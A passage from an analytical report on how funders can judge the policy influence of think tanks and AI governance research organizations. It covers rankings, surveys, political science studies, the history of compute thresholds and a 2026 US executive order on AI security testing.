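- scholarly citations of the think tank's 2010 publications.

The overall score was the simple average of five indicators, each rescaled so that the average think tank scored 5. The Heritage Foundation came first with 17.4, followed by the Brookings Institution with 11.9 and the Cato Institute with 8.0. RAND was sixth with 4.6.

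Equal weights let one extreme figure decide the order. Heritage had about 766,000 social media followers, 26 times as many as RAND, and that indicator supplied 7.3 of Heritage's 17.4 points. Without that indicator, Brookings would have led Heritage by 14.4 to 12.6. Clark and Roodman suspect that many people follow ideological think tanks partly to declare their own values.

They then divided each think tank's figures by its annual spending. Cato moved up to first, and the Center for a New American Security, which spent $5 million a year, rose from 17th to third. RAND, which spent $267 million, fell to last. A report that answers a government client's question may attract few followers or journalists, so RAND's last place is weak evidence about its influence on its clients.

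The 2013 paper acknowledged that its method favoured its authors' own employer, a small organization that relies on public outreach. Adjusting for budget lifted the organization from 12th to fourth. An update by the Center for Global Development (2015) found aggregate rankings much the same a year or so later, and called public attention "a good marker" of influence. This stability shows that the index measures something lasting, but that could be fame rather than influence. The 2013 paper was more cautious, noting that some think tanks succeed by staying out of sight.

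Researchers at Indiana University's Center for Evaluation and Education Policy (CEEP) rank American organizations that work on education policy, and the people in them, separately for influence on policy discussions and for expertise. Both their first ranking, in 2024, and *Ranking Think Tanks in Education Policy* (2025) found that the two often differed widely. In the 2025 ranking, the Manhattan Institute was among the leaders for influence but ranked well below that for expertise. Its best-known commentator on education, Christopher Rufo, came first by a wide margin for influence but tied for 122nd of 185 people for expertise. Some organizations, including the American Enterprise Institute, New America and the Urban Institute, ranked at or near the top of both lists.

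Seven of the ten most influential people worked for conservative organizations, while the expertise rankings were more politically mixed. CEEP calls such rankings an inexact science, and a different choice of measures could change the order. Scoring influence and expertise separately is still useful to a funder, because an AI institute that journalists and legislators constantly quote may do more harm than one that nobody quotes if none of its staff understand how companies train models.

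### Asking think tanks about their own success

On Think Tanks, which studies the sector, surveys think tanks every year. *State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025) describes the spring 2025 survey, which went to more than 3,000 contacts and received usable answers from 333 organizations in 102 countries. Seventy percent said they had "directly contributed" to a particular public policy over the previous five years, down from 77 percent the year before.

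The 70 percent figure is the share of think tanks that reported at least one success in five years, not the share of their attempts that succeeded. If every think tank made 100 recommendations over five years, and governments adopted each one with a probability of only 1.2 percent, 70 percent of think tanks would have at least one success to report.

The 333 respondents also do not represent the rest, because organizations chose whether to answer, and those with successes to report may have been more willing to. About 233 said they had contributed to a policy. If each of the 3,000 contacts represented one think tank, the true share could be anywhere from 8 percent, if none of the nonrespondents had contributed to a policy, to 97 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot narrow the range.

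Nobody checked the survey answers either, and "directly contributed" can cover anything from drafting a clause to attending a consultation. Ten think tanks can all say yes because of the same law. On Think Tanks' *Think tanks and impact* (2025) describes a Jamaican minister who enthusiastically endorsed a report by the Caribbean Policy Research Institute but carried out none of its recommendations in the next seven years. A think tank surveyed in the week of such an endorsement might well have said yes.

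Some of the survey's patterns may reflect how people report success. Organizations with a team for monitoring and evaluation were roughly 2.5 times more likely to report a contribution than similar organizations without one. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that such teams may help think tanks learn what works, or may be better at finding successes to report. Nearly 88 percent of those who found their national media receptive reported a contribution, against 33 percent of those who found the media not at all receptive. The same person answered both questions, so this pattern could appear even if media receptiveness had no effect, because optimistic respondents may give more positive answers to both.

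The survey is more useful for comparing think tanks' circumstances, such as their funding or the political pressure they face, than for judging how effective they are. On Think Tanks itself now argues that adoption of recommendations is too narrow a measure, and proposes looking at trust, coalitions and changes in public debate. These may matter more than adoption, but they are even harder for an outsider to verify.

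### Three tests for a proxy indicator

Any proxy indicator needs checking before a funder relies on it, and three tests would do most of the work.

If two indicators built from different evidence both track the same quality, they should put organizations in a similar order. Clark and Roodman compared their counts with McGann's votes. The correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.43 for use of the internet and social media. For use of the press it was 0.27, which could easily be chance. They attribute the disagreement to voters' mistaken impressions, though they accept that their own data may have missed something. Part of it may also come from dividing the counts by budget, which voters had no particular reason to do. Even close agreement would not have shown that either indicator tracks policy impact, since two measures of fame would also agree. Officials'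 unprompted opinions, or decisions reconstructed from documents, would make a better comparison.

Testing whether an indicator separates effective from ineffective organizations requires a group of organizations whose effectiveness is known from other evidence. Suppose a quarter of institutes are effective, and that 80 percent of the effective ones and 60 percent of the rest testified to Congress last year. Learning that an institute testified then raises the probability that it is effective only from 25 to 31 percent. If just 10 percent of the ineffective ones had testified, the probability would rise to 73 percent. An indicator's usefulness therefore depends on how rarely ineffective organizations score well, which an annual report cannot show.

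To test whether an indicator of reputation predicts later policy change, an evaluator would record it now, wait several years, and then check which organizations had contributed to new rules. The evaluator needs to record the indicator first because journalists often look for experts after a law passes, so coverage can be a result of policy change. The evaluator should also compare organizations with similar budgets, since larger ones do more publicity and more policy work. The closest evidence in the On Think Tanks survey gives little support for using publicity as an indicator. The survey found no link between communications spending and reported policy contributions, though both are self-reported.

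The table applies the tests to four common indicators. No one appears to have run the third test on AI governance research organizations, so that column lists only reasons an indicator might pass or fail it.

| Indicator | Agrees with independent measures | Separates effective from ineffective | Predicts later policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media mentions | Weakly: 0.27 with expert votes on use of the press | Poorly: polls and controversy also attract coverage | Untested; coverage often follows a change |
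| Downloads | Untested; organizations usually count their own | Poorly: students and automated programs download too | Untested; little reason to expect it |
| Testimony counts | Untested, but public records make the count reliable | Somewhat: a committee chose the witness, though often a sympathetic one | Untested; hearings often come before a vote |
| Rankings | Weakly: 0.27 and 0.43 between votes and counts | Poorly: size and fame weigh heavily | Untested; past winners returned to the ballot automatically |

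Media mentions and downloads can be misleading indicators of policy impact. The Pew Research Center had the second-highest count of media mentions among the 18 American think tanks, which Clark and Roodman attribute to its frequent opinion polls. The most downloaded paper in the University of Pennsylvania's online repository in 2020 was McGann's previous ranking of think tanks, with 392,990 downloads in eleven months. Testimony is the best of these indicators because the count rises only when an official acts.

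### When organizations aim at the measure

Even an indicator that passes all three tests can become unreliable once people have a reason to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the same can happen to a count of press mentions.

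Suppose two institutes each have 100 working days a month. Both spend 20 on the press and 80 on briefing officials, at ten days a briefing. Journalists quote institute A more because its research is better, so A gets 15 mentions and B gets 10. Mentions are then a fair guide to quality. A funder now announces that grants will depend on mentions. B moves 40 days from briefings to the press, which triples its mentions to 30 and cuts its briefings from eight to four. A changes nothing. The funder now prefers B, although B's research has not improved and it has less contact with officials.

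Some indicators of reputation can be manipulated. Clark and Roodman feared that the quickest way for a think tank to rise in McGann's index was to campaign for votes or trade them with other think tanks. Ten nominations were enough to reach the ballot. McGann forbade voters to rank their own organizations and said that his team watched for this, but people could still vote for their friends' organizations.

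A think tank could climb the rankings by becoming better known, without producing better research or more useful advice. Ed Feulner, a founder of the Heritage Foundation, thought the competition was healthy and said in *Heritage Mourns the Loss of James McGann* (2021) that it gave think tanks a reason to improve. High places were also good publicity, and the Cato Institute announced its first place for profile per dollar in a press release, *Cato Tops New U.S. Think Tanks Rankings*.

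An indicator degrades faster when organizations can raise it easily without doing anything useful. Downloads take almost no effort to inflate. Publication counts are getting easier to inflate, since 71 percent of the think tanks in the On Think Tanks survey used AI tools in 2025, mainly for communications and research, up from 57 percent a year earlier. Testimony is harder to inflate because committees control the invitations, though an institute can still court friendly committee staff.

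Whether funders should score grantees at all is disputed, but those who do can slow the scores' loss of reliability. A funder can pick five press mentions or briefings at random each year and ask what came of them, including by calling the officials concerned. An institute that cannot predict which five the funder will choose gains little from adding inconsequential ones.

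## What political science has found about think tank influence

Political scientists have studied whether think tanks change policy at all, and their answers vary with the method. Interviews and case studies suggest real but limited influence. A statistical comparison of American states found hardly any. An experiment in Brazil found that presenting research to the right official can change policy. None of these studies is about AI.

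### Interviews, case studies and testimony counts

Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, drew on 135 interviews with people in think tanks, policymaking and funding organizations, and a survey of congressional staff and journalists. The book also examines experts' role in three American debates: health care and telecommunications reform in the 1990s, and the tax cut of 2001. Rich found that the number of think tanks active in American politics had more than quadrupled since the 1970s, but their influence had not grown in proportion. Rich blames the newer institutes, many of which had a known ideology and sought publicity aggressively. Officials came to see their research as ammunition and to trust experts in general less.

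Officials know whom they trust, so interviews with them are good evidence about think tanks' credibility but weaker evidence about total influence, which nobody measured in the 1970s. Crowding could also explain part of the pattern. If four times as many institutes compete for the attention of the same 535 members of Congress, each will have less influence even if officials trust them as much as before. But if Rich is right, an AI governance research organization that seeks press coverage to impress its funders may be losing credibility with the officials it wants to reach.

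The Canadian political scientist Donald Abelson warned against confusing visibility with influence. In *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), he compared American and Canadian think tanks, using press mentions and appearances before legislative committees, and argued that a think tank's influence depends on the stage a policy has reached. A think tank that is good at drawing attention to a problem may have little say when officials write the rule.

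*Predators and Principles* (Bland 2020), a doctoral dissertation, followed Abelson in using congressional testimony as a measure of influence. Institutes that were more active on social media, or that conservative media mentioned more, tended to testify more. But committees may invite people whose names they already know from the media, so this link does not show that publicity brings influence. Think tanks as a group testify to Congress four times as often as advocacy groups, according to a 2012 finding by the political scientist Matt Grossmann, cited in *Think tanks and strategic policy-making* (Fraussen and Halpin 2017).

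More recently, the political scientist E. J. Fagan has attributed a larger role to think tanks. Interviewed by Grossmann (2024) in *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, Fagan finds that partisan institutes such as the Heritage Foundation helped to polarize debate in Congress, including over which issues it should deal with. In Fagan's account, these institutes replaced the nonpartisan experts Congress used to rely on, and each party now gets its proposals, and the figures to justify them, from friendly institutes.

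The timing fits, since Heritage opened in 1973 and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. But parties already drifting apart would have wanted their own experts, and a Congress that had cut its staff would have needed outside ones. Fagan's finding is compatible with Rich's, because an institute can lose the trust of undecided officials and still supply most of its party's ideas.

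### Free-market think tanks in the American states

Statistical studies try to replace these judgements with measurement. Leeson, Ryan and Williamson (2012) describe *Think tanks* as the first paper to do so for economic policy. They studied free-market institutes in the American states, which grew in number from five in 1985 to 55 about 25 years later. These institutes suit a statistical test because they are numerous and have similar goals: lower taxes, less spending and a smaller government workforce.

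The data cover 51 institutes in 45 states from 1997 to 2009. Leeson and colleagues worked out from tax filings how much the institutes in each state spent each year per thousand residents, which was about $100 on average. They compared this with eight outcomes:

- the sales tax rate, and the lowest and highest rates of state income tax;
- state spending per person in total, on education and on welfare;
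- the number of state employees per thousand residents, and their wages.

Their model controls for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected every state in the same year. Ohio therefore counts as evidence of influence only if, say, its taxes fell relative to those of other states after its institutes had spent more than usual. Because research takes time to have an effect, they tried delays of one, two, three and four years, giving 32 estimates in all.

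Two of the 32 estimates were statistically significant at the 10 percent level, fewer than the three or so expected by chance alone. Both concerned the sales tax. More spending was associated with a lower rate one year later but a higher rate after two years. The two-year estimate may be missing a minus sign, because it is negative and nearly the same size when the model includes a state's income or the share of Republicans in its legislature. Even the one-year association is small, since doubling the average institute budget would go with a sales tax about 0.09 percentage points lower, when the average rate was 4.8 percent.

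These weak results do not prove that the institutes had no effect, because some of the estimates are very imprecise. The same doubling is associated with an estimated cut of 0.4 percentage points in the top income tax rate after four years, but the plausible range runs from a cut of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.3. The data therefore cannot rule out a cut of a full point, which would be a great success for an institute with a small budget.

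Leeson and colleagues ran the same test on lobby groups, measured by their donations to candidates for state office, and found a stronger link. Of the 112 estimates for these groups, 18 were significant at the 10 percent level, against about 11 expected by chance. Seven were significant at the 1 percent level, against about one expected by chance. Two of those seven run in the wrong direction, since more money from anti-tax donors was associated with higher spending on education and higher government wages. The evidence of influence is therefore only modestly stronger for lobby groups than for think tanks.

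A summary headed *Think Tanks*, on the website of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, states these findings more strongly. It reports that the institutes had a "pro-market" effect on several policies and that the effect of lobby groups "dwarfed" it. The summary probably describes an earlier draft, as the published paper makes no causal claim about the institutes or the lobby groups.

### Why spending and policy can move together

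Leeson and colleagues avoid causal claims because the same data can fit several different causes, which economists call the identification problem. Suppose voters in one state turn against taxes. The legislature cuts taxes, and the same shift in opinion brings donations to the state's free-market institute. The institute's spending then rises as taxes fall, even if nobody reads its reports. Controlling for permanent differences between states doesn't help, because voters' opinions changed during the study.

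This bias would usually make think tanks look more influential than they are, so finding almost no link is stronger evidence of weak influence than it first seems. But if donors give most where they are losing, spending will rise as taxes do, which would hide any real influence.

One remedy is an instrument, meaning something that changes think tank spending and can affect policy only through that spending. An unexpected bequest to one institute might work. Leeson and colleagues tried several instruments, but all predicted spending too poorly to be useful.

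The clearest positive result in the paper by Leeson and colleagues is that residents of states where think tanks spent more in 1997 to 2002 held more free-market views on welfare and government intervention, though not on taxes, in 2003 to 2008. They suggest that think tanks may work slowly, through public opinion. But this part of the study compares only 35 to 40 states at a single point in time and doesn't control for permanent differences between them. Residents of conservative states may always have held these views, and may have funded the think tanks because of them.

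*The Global Spread of Think Tanks and Economic Freedom*, which covers nearly 500 free-market think tanks in nearly 100 countries, has a more favourable result. It finds that economic freedom rose more over five- and ten-year periods in countries whose free-market think tanks had more combined years of operation. Here too, a third factor could explain the correlation. When communist governments in Eastern Europe fell, markets opened and it became possible to found free-market institutes.

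GovAI has grown quickly, and governments have written many more AI rules since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. This correlation doesn't show that AI governance research organizations influenced the rules, because better AI systems would have increased both even if no official had read a GovAI report.

### Who won on 98 issues

Studies of influence often start with famous laws, which leaves out the efforts that failed. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this by sampling organizations from the reports that lobbyists must file with Congress, giving busier organizations a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. The researchers used more than 300 interviews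 to identify who was on each side, and checked what had happened about four years later.

About 60 percent of the campaigns Baumgartner and colleagues studied failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. On each issue, they compared the sides' lobbying budgets, campaign donations, membership and other assets. The side with more resources won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the measure, which is close to chance.

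One reason is that rich and poor organizations often work together. Telephone companies recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to help abolish a 3 percent tax on calls, and still lost. Drug companies and AIDS activists, usually opponents, jointly asked for more public money for AIDS drugs and got it. Because everyone on a side gets the same outcome, one member's wealth is a poor predictor of which side will win. Money may still matter earlier, since a review from the Cato Institute notes that it gets groups into Washington policy debates.

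Of all the resources a side could have, only having allies in government correlated with winning. Support from committee leaders or senior department officials correlated with success on three of the four measures. Support from party leaders and the White House did not, often because both sides had it. Officials made up 41 percent of the main participants, and few were neutral. A researcher who influences policy is therefore often helping officials who already want to act, as Ash Carter did with the Senate staff in 1991. As with think tank spending, cause and effect are hard to separate, because officials may join the side that looks likely to win.

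Policy tends to stay the same, so an organization trying to stop a new rule is more likely to get the outcome it wants than one trying to create a rule. Funders should take this into account when they assess claims of success. The Senate kept existing policy in place when it voted down the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, so a claim to have defeated the moratorium needs more evidence than a claim to have created a law.

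The study also gives some support to funders who accept many failures in the hope of a few big successes, because policy tended to change substantially when advocates did win. The Progressive Policy Institute quotes the book's finding that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, so a funder who judges a campaign after two years may give up too early.

The study is better evidence about lobbying than about think tanks. Think tanks and foundations together made up only 6 percent of the outside participants, and few of them appeared on more than one or two issues. Every issue in the sample had a registered lobbyist working on it, so an idea that a think tank was developing before any lobbyist took an interest could not have entered the sample.

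### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

An experiment can solve the identification problem, because the researchers decide who hears about the research. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments that together involved 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. The main one took place at a convention for recently elected mayors in 2016:

1. The researchers randomly divided 1,818 mayors into two groups. They invited 881 to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue and left the other 937 uninvited.
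2. A local instructor presented studies showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.
3. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations phoned the mayors and their tax officials.

Among the uninvited municipalities, 32 percent used reminder letters. Attending the session raised this share by about 10 percentage points. Mayors who choose to attend may be keener than those who don't, so the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones. The gap was roughly 4 points, and dividing it by the attendance rate of 0.38, to allow for invited mayors who stayed away, gives the 10 points. Across the 881 invitations, the gap amounts to about 34 extra municipalities using the letters.

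The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about zero to 21 points, but other evidence makes a real effect more likely. Tax officials, who had not been at the session and had little reason to flatter the researchers, reported almost the same increase as mayors did. Both groups also gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters worked.

The other experiment tested whether officials want research. Hjort and colleagues offered 764 officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes in exchange for some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more for larger studies and moved their beliefs towards the results, although about a quarter did not change their minds.

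Reminder letters are an unusually easy case because they are cheap and uncontroversial, several trials had shown that they work, and mayors have the power to adopt them. The invitation came from an association that mayors trusted, and Hjort and colleagues warn that officials may respond differently to research from a think tank. They also could not rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well. No one has run trials on whether incident reporting reduces harm from AI, so an AI governance research organization has no comparable results to present.

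Later work suggests that ease of adoption can matter more than the strength of the evidence. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to how they communicated with residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the results did little to predict which changes they adopted. The most important factor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent, since the city could keep using the improved version without further setup.

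### When influence is likeliest

Together, this work suggests four conditions that favour influence, but nobody has tested them directly by comparing think tanks that met them with those that did not.

- **A technical subject.** Officials need outside help most where they lack expertise. The citation data from Kim and colleagues point the same way, with the reservations already given.
- **Little public attention.** Once an issue becomes prominent, opponents mobilize. In the fight over trade with China, one side had the House Democrats' vote-counting operation and the other had the White House and three former presidents.
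- **An early stage.** Research can shape an official's options before he or she has chosen one. After that it mostly serves as ammunition.
- **Sympathetic officials.** Baumgartner and colleagues found that allies inside government were the only resource that went with winning.

The Brazilian and American city studies suggest that it also helps if a policy is cheap and simple to adopt. Fraussen and Halpin, who study the institutes themselves, propose that long-term policy advice requires research capacity, independence and a long time horizon.

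Two of the conditions also have drawbacks. A sympathetic official might have acted anyway. Low public attention keeps opponents away, but most issues lobbyists raise in Washington fail to advance because nobody pays attention to them.

### AI policy in 2022 and 2026

American controls on chip exports came close to meeting all four conditions in 2022. The rules the Commerce Department issued that October depended on technical thresholds, such as how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips. Few members of the public paid attention to them, and the approach was new. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had worked in the White House until that year. If any AI governance research organizations had a large effect on policy in that period, these controls are the most plausible example.

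Rules for the most capable AI models were at an even earlier stage, which was not an advantage because Congress had no serious bill for an incident-reporting proposal to amend, and few officials were asking for one. The European Union was further along, since the Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators took up general-purpose models only afterwards, so they faced a new technical question in a law they were already writing. This is probably better for a think tank than a subject on which no law is expected.

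By 2026 AI policy as a whole no longer met the condition of low public attention. Thousands of people had commented on the White House's 2025 action plan. In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on elections. The Trump administration was openly attacking the effective altruism movement. Rich's finding about credibility applies here, so an official who associates an institute with one camp may discount its technical work too.

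Both parties still have sympathetic officials, but they also have hostile ones, and opponents now bring their own experts. Many choices are also past the early stage. California has a law on frontier developers, and companies and governments have already fought over the wording of the EU's code of practice.

Narrower questions within these disputes can still meet the conditions. The Chip Security Act is publicly contested, but if it passes, the Commerce Department may still have to choose how to check a chip's location. That choice is technical, few voters will notice it, and officials will not have settled it in advance. Congress also remains short of staff who specialize in AI.

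Public attention also produces more decisions to influence. Suppose, for illustration, that an institute has a one-in-five chance of shaping each of five decisions in a quiet year, and a one-in-40 chance of shaping each of 60 decisions in a busy year. It can expect to shape one decision in the quiet year and 1.5 in the busy one, even though each attempt is one-eighth as likely to succeed. No one has measured whether the number of AI decisions has grown faster than the difficulty of influencing them.

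## Slow influence through ideas and agendas

Research organizations can influence policy by changing which problems officials recognize and which remedies they know about, years before anyone drafts a rule. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, as distinct from influence over which option officials choose. This influence is easy to claim but hard to check. A bill, a citation or an appointment has a date, so an evaluator knows where to start looking, but a gradual change in officials' thinking usually does not.

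### Enlightenment and open windows

Carol Weiss thought that most social research affects policy through "enlightenment", in which officials absorb concepts and ways of looking at an issue from many studies until these ideas seem like common sense. In a 1977 article that Conaway quotes, Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

According to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of Weiss's 1979 paper, a study can change a decision directly only if the decision is well defined and depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear, arrive while officials are still deciding, and not offend strong political interests. Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect these conditions to be met often. She also did not think enlightenment was reliably good, because weak or sensational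 findings spread in the same way as sound ones.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave events a larger role. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on several years of interviews about American health and transport policy, describes three largely separate processes. Officials notice problems, often because of a crisis or a new statistic. Specialists work out proposals and argue over them for years. Elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians want. Occasionally the three come together and a "policy window" opens, usually not for long. Somebody must already have a proposal ready, because by then it is too late to start designing one. The Soviet collapse opened such a window in 1991, and Ash Carter's report was finished in time for it.

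The two theories imply measuring influence at different times. If Weiss is right, an evaluator should interview officials every few years, starting before the organization does its work, and compare how they describe the problem. On Think Tanks also argues that judging influence by a single moment or result is misleading, because research's contribution often becomes clear only over time. If Kingdon is right, there are two good times to measure. Before a policy window opens, the evaluator can check whether the proposal has legal wording, a cost estimate and officials who know it. Soon after the window closes, while people still have their drafts and memories, the evaluator can check which parts were adopted. Between those two checks, the lack of a law is weak evidence of failure.

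An organization can use Kingdon's theory to excuse any failure by saying that the policy window has not opened yet. A funder can guard against this by asking the organization to predict in writing which events would open the window and what the organization would do in the first month afterward.

It is also difficult to tell whether research changed officials' thinking or only justified what they already wanted. Gilman argues in *The Quiet Power Behind Policy* that think tanks matter most when they make an unthinkable proposal seem sensible, but concedes that many politicians look for ideas that fit what they already want. Dates help distinguish the two, because an idea is more likely to have influenced officials if they were discussing it before they had a political reason to want it.

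### How to trace an idea

Tracing an idea takes five steps:

1. Describe the idea so narrowly that a document either contains it or doesn't. "AI needs oversight" is too vague. "Developers must report any model trained with more than a set amount of computing" will do.
2. Find the earliest dated statement, including statements that use other words.
3. Follow the terms and numbers through papers, hearings, drafts and laws, noting who used them and whom those people had worked with. Databases such as AGORA, which tracks AI governance documents and marks the ones no longer in force, make this quicker.
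4. Follow similar ideas that no organization promoted. If just as many of them became law, promotion made little difference.
5. Look for independent invention, meaning people who reached the same idea without contact with its promoters, or who would soon have done so because it was obvious.

Text-reuse detection can help with the third step when the original wording survives. The last two steps require the most judgement, and an organization writing about its own influence has the least incentive to take them.

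### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of calculations a computer performs to train an AI model. A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models above a certain amount. The idea is easy to trace because it usually comes with a number. These are the main documents from its first year and a half:

- 19 April 2023: Jason Matheny, by then head of RAND, suggests that the government make companies report training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> "bit operations", along with large clusters of chips and large models. His testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Matheny's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), names the legal authority to use, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.
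- July 2023: Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, make the case for regulating the most capable models. They come from 22 institutions, including GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.
- 19 September 2023: Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked at the White House, suggests a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023).
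- October 2023: Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest starting lower, at the compute used for existing models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an order, printed as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that makes companies report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
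- August 2024: the EU's AI Act comes into force, with extra duties for models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

A small group developed the idea of compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites only four works that proposed them, and Heim is an author of at least two.

RAND has the strongest claim to the American version. Alstott proposed the same figure 41 days before Biden signed the order, and Matheny had named the legal authority that the order used. Both had worked at the White House, so they had a route to the people drafting it. The order did not contain all six of Alstott's recommendations, although the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote in a hostile letter to Matheny that it did. Alstott wanted the government to be able to hold back unsafe models, whereas the order made companies notify officials, report how they protected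 their models and share test results. Alstott also proposed covering clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. That many Nvidia A100s perform about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, about a thirtieth of the order's threshold of 10<sup>20</sup>.

The matching number is weaker evidence than it looks. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls 10<sup>26</sup> arbitrary, lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4. Anybody who wanted a round number somewhat above the compute used to train the largest existing models would have chosen 10<sup>26</sup>. Matheny's earlier figure of 10<sup>27</sup> bit operations doesn't match, because with 16-bit calculations it equals about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> ordinary operations.

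Comparing compute with less favoured ideas reveals little about think tanks' influence, because the alternatives were also less practical. Officials could have sorted models by their number of users or by tests of what they can do. Heim and Koessler point out that a company can estimate compute cheaply before it starts training, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure. Nobody can count a model's users before its release. An official without a think tank's advice might therefore have chosen compute too. Matheny's proposal to report models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, had the same sponsor as the compute threshold, but it survived only as a looser phrase in the order's definition of covered models.

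The evidence that governments arrived at compute thresholds independently is weak. The EU set its threshold ten times lower than the American one, but it settled its text after Biden's executive order. An early draft of a Chinese AI law used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI", but its drafters could have read the same papers as everyone else.

The most likely account is that RAND helped put the 10<sup>26</sup> figure and the legal basis into the order. The general idea came from a small, overlapping group that included employees of AI companies, and it would probably have reached Washington without any single member's help. Dated White House drafts could overturn this account, particularly if one from before September already contained the figure.

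An evaluator's verdict also depends on the year of the evaluation. At the end of 2023 the idea looked like a clear success. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that no known model had yet crossed its reporting threshold, though companies also had to report planned models. By the end of 2025 California had put the same number into law. The idea outlasted the original rule, as Weiss would expect. Whether it made anyone safer is a separate question, since all these thresholds rely on figures that companies report themselves, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

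### Did events drive the June 2026 order?

The Trump administration resisted most new AI rules for more than a year. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

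Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) concludes from the order that sufficiently capable models "force a government response whatever the politics". If so, years of work on ideas did little to bring the order about.

Much of the order fits this explanation. The AI company Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model that could break into computer networks on its own. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026) names Mythos and a similar OpenAI model as the catalyst. The order deals with hacking and never mentions biological weapons, which had worried Alstott more in 2023. It also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding and patching software flaws. Early access follows from the same worry, because a bank wants to patch a flaw before attackers get a model that can find it,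 and a competent official could have quickly come up with that idea.

Several parts nonetheless resemble older proposals. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for internal and external testing before release (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Alstott proposed safety reviews before deployment that September. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, written while Biden's order was in force, comes closest to the clearinghouse. In its scenario, the federal cybersecurity agency works with a developer and infrastructure operators, using the developer's model to find and patch flaws. The word "frontier" also appeared earlier, in the title of a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whereas Biden's order used "dual-use foundation models." But AI companies use the word too, so the order's drafters could have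 adopted it without reading the paper.

These matches would pass only a hoop test, meaning they are consistent with influence but don't establish it. No figure, phrase or mistake in the order is known to come from a particular earlier document. The most recent research to diagnose the problem also pointed away from the remedy the order adopted. Seven months before the order, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) wrote that the government was "playing catch-up" and that voluntary information-sharing fell short, yet the order relies on volunteers.

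The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, laid some of the groundwork. Four weeks before Trump signed, it had agreed with several developers on early access to their models, according to EY. The office began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. If AI governance research organizations helped create the institute, they may have sped up the 2026 response even if no one copied their text.

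Politics shaped the text of Trump's AI executive order. On 6 May the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked about proving models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Some officials considered a draft that made government access compulsory, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*. The draft that companies saw later that month made access voluntary and asked for at least 90 days. Trump postponed signing it after reported objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, while OpenAI was said to support it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The final text cut the 90 days to 30. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was pressing for faster action, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai,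 Sakellariadis et al., 2026).

The events explanation therefore accounts well for why the order was issued, when, and on what subject, but poorly for its terms. One case also can't show that governments always respond to events. Alstott told senators in 2023 that existing models could already help with biological attacks, and the government still revoked the order that had addressed this risk. Officials seem to respond to dangers they have seen demonstrated, which is a narrower claim than Founders Pledge makes.

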